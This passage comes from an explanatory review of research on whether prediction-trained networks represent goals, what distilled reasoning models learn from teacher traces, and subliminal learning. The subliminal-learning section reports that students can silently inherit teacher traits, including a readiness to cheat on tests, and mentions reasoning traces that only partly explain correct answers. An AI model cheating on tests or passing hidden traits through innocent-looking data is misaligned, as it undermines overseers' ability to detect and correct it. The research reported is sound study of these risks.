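Kobayashi and colleagues then trained linear probes to identify which of the four subgoals a grid-world expert was currently pursuing. The probes were right about 30% of the time in the early layers of the six-layer network and about 50% from the middle onwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Even an ideal observer would make many mistakes, because an expert's first steps often fit several subgoals. As an expert took more steps, the probes gave more probability to the correct subgoal, as an ideal observer would.

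The probes near the output became less accurate when the network had trained for more than 100,000 steps. The network may still have represented the subgoals, because longer training improved its results in the intervention experiments. The last layer only has to specify the next action, so the subgoal may have become harder to read there.

For the intervention, the researchers froze the network and added a "controller" at one layer:

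e ← e + U e

Here e is the layer's activity and U is a matrix. They used the true subgoal labels to train one matrix for each subgoal, so that the network would assign high probability to the actions of an expert pursuing that subgoal. In the grid world, each matrix could change the activity along at most 16 of its 256 dimensions.

They then switched the controllers on in a new order and let the network's outputs move the agent. The grid-world test had six subgoals instead of three, and none of its transitions between subgoals had occurred in the training tasks. The network completed a high proportion of these tests when the controller was near its middle layer, and the ant passed a similar test. A linear change at a single layer is too simple to find a way around randomly placed walls, so the frozen network must have supplied most of the navigation. It had learned how to reach each subgoal,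 and a small change could redirect it from one to another.

This result shows that researchers can select a subgoal inside the network, but because of the true labels, it doesn't show that the controllers act on the same activity that the probes read. The probes worked well up to the output, while the controllers worked best in the middle layers, presumably because the network needs the later layers to turn a subgoal into a particular step.

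In a further experiment without the labels, a second network, the metacontroller, learned to generate controllers and to decide when to switch between them. Its switches coincided with the experts' changes of subgoal, but only when the predictor had finished training and stayed frozen. These controllers had smaller effects. Switching on a "go to blue" controller partway through an episode raised the ant's rate of reaching its target from 23% to 36%. For a transition that never occurred in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%.

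Without a controller, the predictor completed the new tasks only about once in a million attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning, using an adapted version of DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm, therefore had almost no successes to reward. Reinforcement learning succeeded when it chose among the metacontroller's controllers instead. The predictor could pursue each subgoal, but when sampled in the usual way it combined them only as the experts had.

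### Agents that respond to each other

Much text records several people responding to one another, and a predictor might track each person separately or treat the whole exchange as one system. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, tested which of these happens using pairs of transducers, each taking the other's output as its input. A four-layer transformer learned to predict both transducers' outputs over eight steps.

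In the main experiment, the first agent had three hidden states and the second had four, counting a memory of its last output. The pair can be in 12 combinations of states, so a belief about the pair as a single system takes 11 numbers (the twelfth follows because probabilities sum to 1). Separate beliefs about each agent take only 2 + 3 = 5. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that separate beliefs lose no information if the agents start out independent and the observer sees everything they exchange. The difference grows quickly with more agents. For five agents passing messages as in the game of telephone, separate beliefs take 40 numbers and a joint belief takes 59,048. When the researchers trained networks on three to five such agents, the number of dimensions in the networks' activity closely matched the number needed for separate beliefs.

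Linear probes recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Probes can also partly recover these beliefs from an untrained network, because it still carries information about its input. In a version with the agents' roles swapped, R² was already at least 0.83 before training, and training then reduced the remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280.

The intervention is stronger evidence. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence and left its belief about the other agent unchanged. They compared the network's next prediction with what an ideal observer would predict after the same substitution. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's unedited prediction and the ideal observer's, and partial edits moved the prediction part of the way.

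The researchers could not get this result just by writing new beliefs along the directions the probes had found, because probes sometimes picked out activity that mirrored the belief but had little effect on the output. They instead fitted the reverse map, from beliefs to activity. The method also worked less well with another type of agent. In the two loops that included it, three of the four edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap, and the fourth moved the prediction away from the target. The cause is unknown.

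These networks tracked the agents that had actually produced the data. But the paper also proves that any process with two streams of outputs can be presented as two transducers in feedback, whatever produced it. The proof splits each step into two:

P(x, y | past) = P(y | past) · P(x | y, past)

The first "agent" produces y according to the first factor, and the second "agent" responds with x according to the second factor. Each factor depends only on past events, so a transducer with enough memory can implement it.

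Under the theorem, a daily record of rainfall and temperature can be described as the work of two agents, one that chooses the rainfall based on past weather and another that responds with a temperature. Putting temperature first gives a different pair of agents. So even if "agents" describe some data, or a network trained on the data keeps two separate beliefs, that does not show that agents produced the data. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest asking whether the description makes prediction more compact. That is a useful test of a description, but a compact description of the weather would not mean that the rain has a purpose.

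A transducer's state is any memory that affects later outputs, such as a count or a mood, so it need not be a goal. The agents in these experiments drew their outputs from fixed tables of probabilities and had no preference among outcomes. Kobayashi's experts, by contrast, took different routes to the same colour when the walls moved. Their actions depended on what would get them there, so the hidden variable in that experiment deserves to be called a goal.

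### Networks that learn from chess engines

A chess engine has the same goal in every game, so networks trained on engines are more like the R1 students. Ruoss and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the chance of winning after each move. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against human players on Lichess.

The network had a weakness in positions that were already won. Several moves had almost the same predicted value, and the network chose among them roughly at random. A smaller version once chose a forced checkmate in five moves over one in three. Occasionally such a network drew or lost a won game, because each extra move was another chance for a mistake. To address this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%.

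The training labels offer a simpler explanation for the network's trouble finishing won games than the idea that it learned the engine's judgement but not its goal of winning. The labels gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, however many moves it took, and the network's input did not include its own earlier moves, so nothing in its data favoured finishing a game. This shows that a student of a goal-directed teacher can lack the teacher's persistence, but it provides little evidence about whether the network represents winning.

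A network that planned towards a constant goal might look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, another very strong engine. They used only its policy network, which proposes a move from a single position without an external search. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not.

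A probe could read the best move two turns ahead, which is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues also replaced the network's activity for one square with activity from a slightly altered position. When they did this for the square where the later move would land, the log-odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential unrelated square reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. The network was therefore using information about a later move to choose the present one.

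*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that look-ahead does not always decide the move, because learned priors can override it.

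*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) explains that Leela's makers train its networks by reinforcement learning on self-play games, so Leela is not a case of pure prediction. Its look-ahead could come partly from that training. Running the same interventions on the networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained would show whether prediction alone can produce look-ahead.

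### Networks that predict human players

A chess player's skill resembles a goal in that it is usually hidden and affects every move. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied a language model trained to predict the text of chess games. A linear probe on this model distinguished players rated below 1,550 from those rated above 2,050 much better than a probe on an untrained network did. The model had apparently learned to estimate a player's skill from the moves so far.

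In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network trained only to predict human moves, with the player's rating as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which the network predicts a serious blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ratings. They then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating. When the network predicted a novice's move, its activity still carried information about threats that the move ignored.

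The researchers then tried to recover the better moves from this activity. In one experiment, they amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. In another, they retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's activity into probabilities for moves.

| Rating given to the network | Best move, original network | Best move, amplified features | Best move, retrained final layer |
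|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1,200–1,399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1,400–1,599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1,600–1,799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,800–1,999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features had almost no effect. Layers retrained only on the network's activity at the highest rating kept most of the improvement at lower ratings. This suggests that the useful information was already there in much the same form, and that the retrained layers did not simply learn to play better from their examples of the best move. The experiment does not show where the original network turns a rating into weaker play. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) finds that higher skill settings make more use of the deeper layers in a related network.

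Finding a concept with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. In Maia-2, probes found the relevant concepts almost perfectly at the lowest rating, but the network's predicted moves did not reflect them. Similarly, a predictor might carry information about a goal that doesn't influence its current output but would under another prompt or after a little more training.

### A language model with its goal in the prompt

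In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model whose training included reinforcement learning. In each prompt, the model received a grid as text and had to move one step at a time towards a goal square. The model made the best move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

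The model also sometimes moved towards objects irrelevant to its task. When a grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Before the model began its written reasoning, a probe with one hidden layer could identify what was in each cell about 75% of the time, and its top prediction for the goal's location was off by less than two cells on average. A linear probe did much worse. On 11-by-11 grids, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 76% for the first probe. After the reasoning, the first probe's accuracy fell to 60%, while information about the next move became easier to read. The map recovered by the probe also helped explain the model's errors. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would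 have been right on the recovered map.

The interventions were less successful. Changing a single layer's activity at the positions where the probes worked had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched all the layers at once. The information may be spread over many layers, or the probes may have detected a copy that the model does not use.

This evidence for a goal representation is weaker than Kobayashi's, but the difference does not show that reinforcement learning makes goals harder to find. GPT-OSS-20B is far larger than the grid-world networks, and the researchers tested it with different interventions. The prompt also stated its goal, so it did not have to infer one. A probe that finds the goal square shows that the model tracks an important location, but the model could track a square without trying to reach it. The attraction to useless keys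 illustrates the difference, since a probe for the goal square would not have revealed that attraction.

### Goals that never vary

In every positive case among networks trained only to predict, the represented variable differed between examples. Kobayashi's experts had different subgoals, Ehrlich's agents had different hidden states, and the chess players had different levels of skill. Probing depends on such variation, as it did with Andreas's encyclopedia, whose authors also differed. If every expert in the grid world had headed for the blue cell, a probe could not have detected that goal, even if the network had calculated a route there at every step.

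None of these experiments trained a predictor on agents with a single shared goal and then tested whether it represented that goal. The training setup used by Ruoss and colleagues came closest, since Stockfish always plays to win, but they measured how well their networks played and did not look for a goal inside them. In the study of GPT-OSS-20B, the instruction to reach the goal square was constant, and the researchers probed for the square's location, which varied.

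The missing test could use controllers like Kobayashi's. Researchers could train one predictor on experts that all head for blue and another on experts that head for different colours, then try to redirect each to red. If the first predictor had learned a general method of finding routes and applied it to blue, a small controller might be enough to redirect it. If it had learned rules that work only for blue, redirecting it would probably take much more training. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because the researchers might have changed the wrong layer, or changed the right one in the wrong way.

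These results make it likely that the R1 students represent the aims that vary within their traces, but they provide no direct evidence about the disposition to reach a correct answer. The students were pretrained before distillation, so a closer test would train a predictor first on experts with different goals and then on experts who all have the same goal. Interventions could then show whether the original goal variable survived and still affected the network's actions.

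## What do distilled reasoning models take from their traces?

A student that writes "wait, let me check" may have learned a way of finding mistakes, or only that such words are common in its teacher's traces. Either would lower its loss. To tell the two apart, researchers have altered the traces to see which changes worsen the student's performance, and altered the internal activity of trained students to see whether their answers change. The results suggest that students learn procedures that help them solve problems, but give less support to the idea that each written step contributes to the answer in the way it appears to.

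### Traces with errors in them

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematical traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They then repeated the training with various faults in the traces. One version used the same number of traces in which QwQ had reached a wrong answer. To change the structure, they had another model split each trace into steps, and then they shuffled the steps, deleted some or replaced some with steps from other traces. They left the written solution at the end intact.

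| Training traces | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests | Change from unaltered traces (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2% | −12.1 |
| Unaltered | 66.3% | |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | −3.2 |
| Half of the digits random | 64.2% | −2.1 |
| 70% of the digits random | 62.0% | −4.3 |
| All digits random | 2.7% | −63.6 |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% | −3.3 |
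| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% | −4.0 |
| Two thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% | −9.1 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | −10.2 |
| Two thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5% | −12.8 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% | −16.8 |
| Two thirds of the steps replaced | 52.0% | −14.3 |
| All steps replaced | 44.5% | −21.8 |

(The paper prints 56.7% for the starting model, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.)

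A student trained only on failed attempts still kept about three quarters of the improvement, perhaps because an attempt that fails through one mistake can contain many sound steps. Small differences in the table mean little. Removing a fifth of the reasoning words gave a lower average (62.3%) than removing half (65.9%), which suggests that chance alone can move the average by a few points.

Disrupting the order of the steps removed most of the benefit, although the students still sounded as if they were reasoning. Over 92% of responses from the student trained on shuffled steps began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The student trained with two thirds of the steps deleted used such words 45 times as often as the starting model but scored slightly lower. A student can therefore copy the style of reasoning alone and gain almost nothing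 from it. Students trained on intact traces must have learned something more, and the shuffling results suggest that it concerns how each step depends on the ones before it.

All these students were trained to predict text with the same loss. The one that opens with "Wait" predicts well, since the traces it trained on often began that way. It differs from the successful student in the source of its training text, so we can't tell whether a model's self-correction works just from knowing that it learned by prediction.

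### Traces for the wrong problem

A more radical change is to pair each problem with the trace from a different problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues did this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), using mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every step a model wrote.

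They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes in three ways: with the solution alone, with the correct trace followed by the solution, or with another maze's trace followed by the correct solution. They also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 mazes with traces in English. The table shows how often the models found a path to the goal.

| Model and training text | Mazes of the kind used in training | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
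|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, solutions only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Small model, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Small model, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, solutions only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The small model trained on swapped traces writes out a search of some other maze and then solves the maze it was given. Its solution is unlikely to depend on the content of the search, because the search concerns a different maze and none of the model's traces passed the program's check. The extra tokens might still help by letting the network do more computation before it answers. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the related proposal that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next and that their English meaning may be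 a poor guide to that computation.

With Qwen3-8B, however, correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze tested, and swapped traces did worse than no traces on four of them. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with those for the small models, since swapped traces still took Qwen far above its original 1.3% on familiar mazes. But training on solutions alone produced most of that improvement too. The Qwen experiment is the closer comparison to the R1 students, which were also pretrained. It suggests that the content of a trace matters when the model has already learned the language the trace is written in. But the researchers warn that Qwen's pretraining data may have included maze problems.

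Training with rewards can also make a model's correct answers less likely to follow valid traces. The researchers took a small model trained on correct traces of a second type of maze and trained it further with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used. Its accuracy on that type rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that followed a fully valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. DeepSeek's rewards likewise depended on the answer and some features of the writing, not on whether each step was sound, so the R1 students may have learned from traces whose steps only partly explain the teacher's success.

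A swapped-trace model can be an excellent predictor by output, because its data contain irrelevant searches followed by correct paths. To predict the path, it has to work out a route in a way the text does not describe. The same could be true of parts of an R1 student's reasoning, so reading its traces is not a reliable way to tell whether it is a predictor by mechanism.

### Changing the activity of R1 students

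In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) first compared five of the R1 students with five ordinary models on 100 varied tasks, using GPT-4o to label each sentence. The students wrote about twice as many sentences, and used a larger share of them to abandon an approach, express uncertainty and test examples, and a smaller share to recall knowledge.

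The researchers then looked for the internal activity behind each behaviour in three students, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For backtracking, they averaged a layer's activity over the passages where the student abandoned an approach, including the token just before each passage, and subtracted the average over all the text. The difference is a steering vector:

steering vector = average activity during backtracking − average activity overall

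Adding the vector to a middle or later layer while a student worked on 50 new tasks made the student backtrack more, and subtracting it made the student backtrack less. Similar vectors controlled how much the student expressed uncertainty and tested examples. The vectors probably capture more than the word "wait", because the researchers avoided early layers, whose activity mostly reflects the word being read.

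Small networks trained to predict agents represent the aims that vary from case to case, and the decision to abandon an approach is an aim that varies within a trace. These vectors are direct evidence that the R1 students represent this decision too, in the sense that their activity both carries the information and affects the output. A predictor by mechanism would need such a variable to forecast what the writer will do next, and a problem solver would need it to decide what to do next. Venhoff and colleagues measured how often each behaviour appeared, which leaves open whether the additional backtracking corrected any errors.

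In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft studied whether the reasoning contributes to the final answer. They made three R1 students skip their reasoning by filling in a statement that they had finished thinking. The students' accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was about 10% higher with reasoning than without it, while R1's was about 5% higher. The researchers also found that some attention heads, which bring information from earlier text to the current token, followed the reasoning from beginning to end as the student wrote its answer. One of these heads helped explain a mistake in which a student simplifying an expression dropped the constant −24. When the student wrote that the constant was 0, the head was attending to an earlier remark that a different term had vanished.

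Zhang and colleagues tested for a causal effect using pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. They took the internal activity at one token of the reasoning for the first question and inserted it into the student's run on the second. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the answer flipped completely, the change reached about 0.5. They describe this as flipping the answer, though 0.5 is only halfway. The token that had this effect stated the conclusion of the reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that a student uses the conclusion it has written when it gives its final answer, but gives little evidence of how the earlier steps led to that conclusion.

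### More attempts, with less success in each

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares R1's students with R1 and with their own starting models to see whose way of searching for answers the students use. It turns each trace into a tree whose branches are partial solutions, and records how the model moves around the tree by calculating, checking or going back. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts the trees, and human inspectors accepted 81% of those it made from R1's mathematical traces. The comparison covers 500 mathematics problems and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

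The two similarity scores below run from 0 to 1. One compares the shapes of the trees, and the other compares how often each kind of move follows another.

| Similarity to R1 | Starting model (14B) | R1 student (14B) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the tree, mathematics | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| Shape of the tree, Game of 24 | 0.360 | 0.426 |
| Pattern of moves, mathematics | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Pattern of moves, Game of 24 | 0.873 | 0.905 |

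On the mathematics problems, distillation hardly changed how the model divided up a problem, but it made the model's pattern of checking and backtracking much more like R1's. The 32-billion-parameter student's trees on these problems stayed closer to its starting model's (0.745) than to R1's (0.716). This fits the results with altered traces, in which the students gained mainly from learning how steps follow one another.

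The students tried more solutions and checked more often than their starting models, but in many cases a smaller share of their attempts was correct. They could still solve more problems by making more attempts. A model that makes one attempt with a 30% chance of success solves 30% of problems, while a model that makes five independent attempts with a 20% chance each finds a correct solution to 67%. This helps in the Game of 24, where a correct solution is easy to recognise, and the students did beat their starting models there. On the mathematics problems, where the success of each attempt matters more, Zeng and colleagues found that a student could do worse than its starting model. In this comparison, the models always wrote the most probable token instead of sampling, which may not suit the students.

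The students also picked up R1's less useful habits, such as continuing to search after finding the answer and returning to a solution they had already tried. A system that chose each step to help reach the answer would have little reason to adopt these habits, while a predictor of R1 has to reproduce them. This is some evidence for imitation, but R1 acquired the habits while training for correct answers, so a goal-directed system can evidently have them too.

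We can't tell whether a student is a predictor or an agent from its success at correcting itself. Suppose a teacher notices and repairs 80% of its errors of a given kind. After such an error, a perfect predictor of that teacher gives a total probability of 80% to continuations that repair it. When sampled, the predictor therefore repairs 80% of these errors, whether or not anything inside it aims at a correct answer. An agent with the teacher's skill would also repair 80%. The two could behave differently only where the teacher's habits and the correct answer lead to different text.

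### Does distillation add new abilities?

When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for departing from the starting model, the optimal result only changes the probabilities of answers that model could already have written. If real training behaves similarly, it should make a model more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems. Researchers test this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers is right. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost always fail in one attempt but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256.

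Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied the measure to models from several families, mostly with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The reinforcement-trained versions scored higher when k was small, but the starting models overtook them as k increased. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. On the two problems the researchers checked, the starting model already gave a high probability to the reasoning that reinforcement-trained models wrote. The 7-billion-parameter R1 student, however, scored higher than its starting model at every k. The researchers concluded that distillation, unlike the reinforcement learning they studied, can introduce new patterns of reasoning.

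Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, propose instead that the R1 students gained new knowledge from their 800,000 samples, not new ways of reasoning. They trained their own student only on a teacher's answers to questions the starting model could already answer at least occasionally. The student's accuracy improved a good deal, but it didn't solve a wider range of problems when given many attempts, and it became worse at the hardest ones. The released DeepSeek student improved in both accuracy and range, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new knowledge because DeepSeek's data also differed in quantity and difficulty.

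Other evidence suggests that distillation works in large part by making existing abilities more reliable. Li and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 16.7% to 56.7% by training it on only 17,000 traces from R1, and a method that changes fewer than 5% of the parameters also worked well. On another set of olympiad problems, a distilled model solved about as many in one attempt as its starting model solved in 2 to 16 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B solved under 10% of those problems in eight attempts, and training on traces helped it only slightly.

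The persona selection model assumes that later training mainly draws out abilities a model already has. The findings from small sets of traces fit this assumption fairly well. DeepSeek's much larger set fits it less well, because the student trained on it could solve problems that its starting model did not solve in hundreds of attempts. Such a student can still be a predictor by output, but its predictions include solutions that its starting model almost never wrote.

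The claim about reinforcement learning remains in dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of the starting model if the training problems suit what the model can currently solve. It cites earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled training widened the range of problems a model could solve, and other studies whose results were more favourable to reinforcement learning when they scored the reasoning as well as the answer. Yue and colleagues had called for longer training and better exploration, so their result is best read as a description of particular training runs from 2025. It does not establish that distillation can supply something reinforcement learning never could, and distillation does not explain how the teacher acquired its own abilities.

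### Do supervised students generalise less well?

Many people suspect that a student trained by prediction memorises its traces, while a model trained by reinforcement learning acquires a skill it can use on new problems. Kim and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of the training method from the effect of the text's source. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model by reinforcement learning, and trained fresh copies of the starting model to predict correct answers from either the starting model itself or the reinforcement-trained one.

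| Model | Training problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Trained to predict its own correct answers | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| Trained to predict the reinforcement-trained model's correct answers | 80.5% | 74.2% |

The model improved little on new problems when it was trained to predict its own correct answers. Training it with the same kind of loss to predict the reinforcement-trained model's answers produced nearly all of that model's improvement on new problems. Reinforcement learning had evidently made the answers better training examples, and a student could benefit from them without any rewards. The better answers were not noticeably longer and did not contain more words like "wait".

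This is good evidence against the idea that training by prediction necessarily produces a shallower skill. But the new problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the experiment does not test unfamiliar kinds of task. In the maze experiments, adding rewards after training on correct traces helped with some unfamiliar mazes but not others. A model trained on one type of maze improved from 40.8% to 63.7% on another type, while a model trained on the second type still solved none of the open caves.

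Results on abilities outside the training subject are mixed too. The small model that Shenfeld and colleagues trained on R1's solutions lost much of its earlier ability, but Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter students mostly kept their ability to follow instructions. They scored between 70.6% and 78.4% on a test of this ability, compared with 78.7% for their starting model and 42.5% for their teacher, QwQ. The students did not inherit all of QwQ's weakness in following instructions, perhaps because the traces contained mathematics and code and gave them few examples of that weakness.

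Zeng and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter R1 student with QwQ-32B, a reinforcement-trained model of the same size. QwQ explored and checked more, while the student succeeded in a larger share of its attempts at the mathematics problems. As the researchers point out, the two models also differed in their data and amount of training, so we cannot tell from this comparison which differences came from the training method. A fairer test would apply both methods to the same starting model and the same problems, then evaluate the resulting models on tasks that neither the traces nor the rewards had covered.

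## Does a student inherit tendencies that its traces do not show?

In experiments, a student trained only to predict its teacher's traces sometimes acquires tendencies of the teacher that never appear in those traces, such as a preference for one animal or a readiness to cheat when a test allows it. This happens most easily when the student started from the same weights as its teacher.

### Subliminal learning

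Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, named it subliminal learning, and published a version of the paper in *Nature* in 2026. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers then train the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists with the ordinary prediction loss. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 phrasings.

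*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a love of cats. After training on about 26,000 lists, a student that could change all its weights freely named the cat 3% of the time, while one that could change each weight matrix along only one direction named it 87% of the time. The restricted training is an extreme form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which developers often use because it requires fewer computing resources.

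*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had concluded from similar results that the effect depends on LoRA. But Feng and colleagues found that unrestricted students also acquire the preference strongly if they train on 500,000 lists. They suggest that a preference is a simple change to a model, which a restricted student makes because it has little room to memorise individual lists, and an unrestricted student makes once there are too many lists to memorise.

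Students trained on lists from a teacher without the instruction do not develop the preference. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers within each answer also destroys the effect, so it depends on the order of the numbers and not only on which ones the teacher used. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports the effect with Python code and with written reasoning about school mathematics problems, which is closer to R1's traces than number lists are. Students often also came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite, sometimes more strongly than the favourite itself.

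The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard instructions at the start of every example. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with those instructions and in 13% without them, compared with 9% for the original model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and none for a more complex bias, the opinion that AI is superior to humans.

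However, abilities can also pass between models. Feng and colleagues used a teacher that had learned to count letters in a text, improving its accuracy from 10% to 93%. Students trained on its answers to ordinary requests became better at counting letters, even though they saw no counting questions.

### Why shared weights matter

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its answers about animals depend on a, and its number lists depend on a + b. Training a copy of the model, the teacher, to love owls raises a by 0.1, which also raises a + b by 0.1. A student with the original weights then learns to match the teacher's lists. Both weights affect the lists equally, so gradient descent raises each by 0.05. The student now matches the lists exactly, but it has also acquired half of the teacher's love of owls. Raising b alone by 0.1 would have matched the lists just as well without changing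 the student's answers about animals, but gradient descent from this starting point changes both weights.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and let the teacher move to θ₀ + Δ as it acquires the trait. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the model's outputs for the training inputs. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, explain the core of the proof. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ. The student takes one small gradient step to bring its own outputs closer to the teacher's. With a squared-error loss, that step is

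student's step = s · JᵀJΔ

where s is a small positive number. Its inner product with Δ shows whether it points towards the teacher or away:

Δ · (student's step) = s · ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, and it points partly towards the teacher whenever the trait affects the outputs. If Δ was a gradient step that reduced some other loss, such as one that rewards a love of owls, the student's step also reduces that loss, to a first approximation. With cross-entropy, a weighting appears between Jᵀ and J, but it cannot make the product negative. The proof holds even if the outputs have no connection with owls.

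The theorem covers a single small training step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, while the student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student saw no digits during training, yet it identified 55% of them correctly on average, where guessing would give 10%.

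At most steps, the student's update pointed very slightly in the direction that improves digit reading. When the researchers removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher does not always inherit the teacher's tendencies. Zhang and Chen trained students to match a teacher's outputs on digits, then tested whether they picked up an error the teacher had learned about pictures of clothing. In small convolutional networks, almost none of the error passed to the student, because the change that caused it hardly affected the digit outputs. In other experiments, the student learned less when the teacher had moved very far from the starting weights, where the approximation in the proof no longer holds.

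*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructing a language model to love an animal acts much like adding a steering vector to its internal activity. Training a student on the teacher's lists of numbers gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers cancelled the vector in the teacher while it wrote its lists, the students acquired almost none of the preference for the animal. The vector changes which numbers a model chooses, but in ways specific to that model. Adding the corresponding vector to OLMo made it worse at predicting the lists written by Qwen, a model from another family.

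### Which distilled models meet the condition?

The theorem does not cover the six released R1 students, because they started from Qwen and Llama models whose weights do not correspond to those of DeepSeek-V3-Base. A step "towards the teacher" therefore has no meaning for them.

Dev3 comes much closer because it started from the same base model as its teacher, Dev2. It also trained on more samples than the 500,000 number lists that were enough for unrestricted students in Feng and colleagues' experiments. But Dev2 was many training steps away from that base model, so the small-step condition does not hold. Nobody has tested Dev3 for hidden traits.

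The current practice of distilling several experts into a main model with the same base is closer to the Dev3 case than to that of the R1 students. But this distillation is usually on-policy, and Feng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to on-policy distillation from a model into itself.

### Transfer between model families

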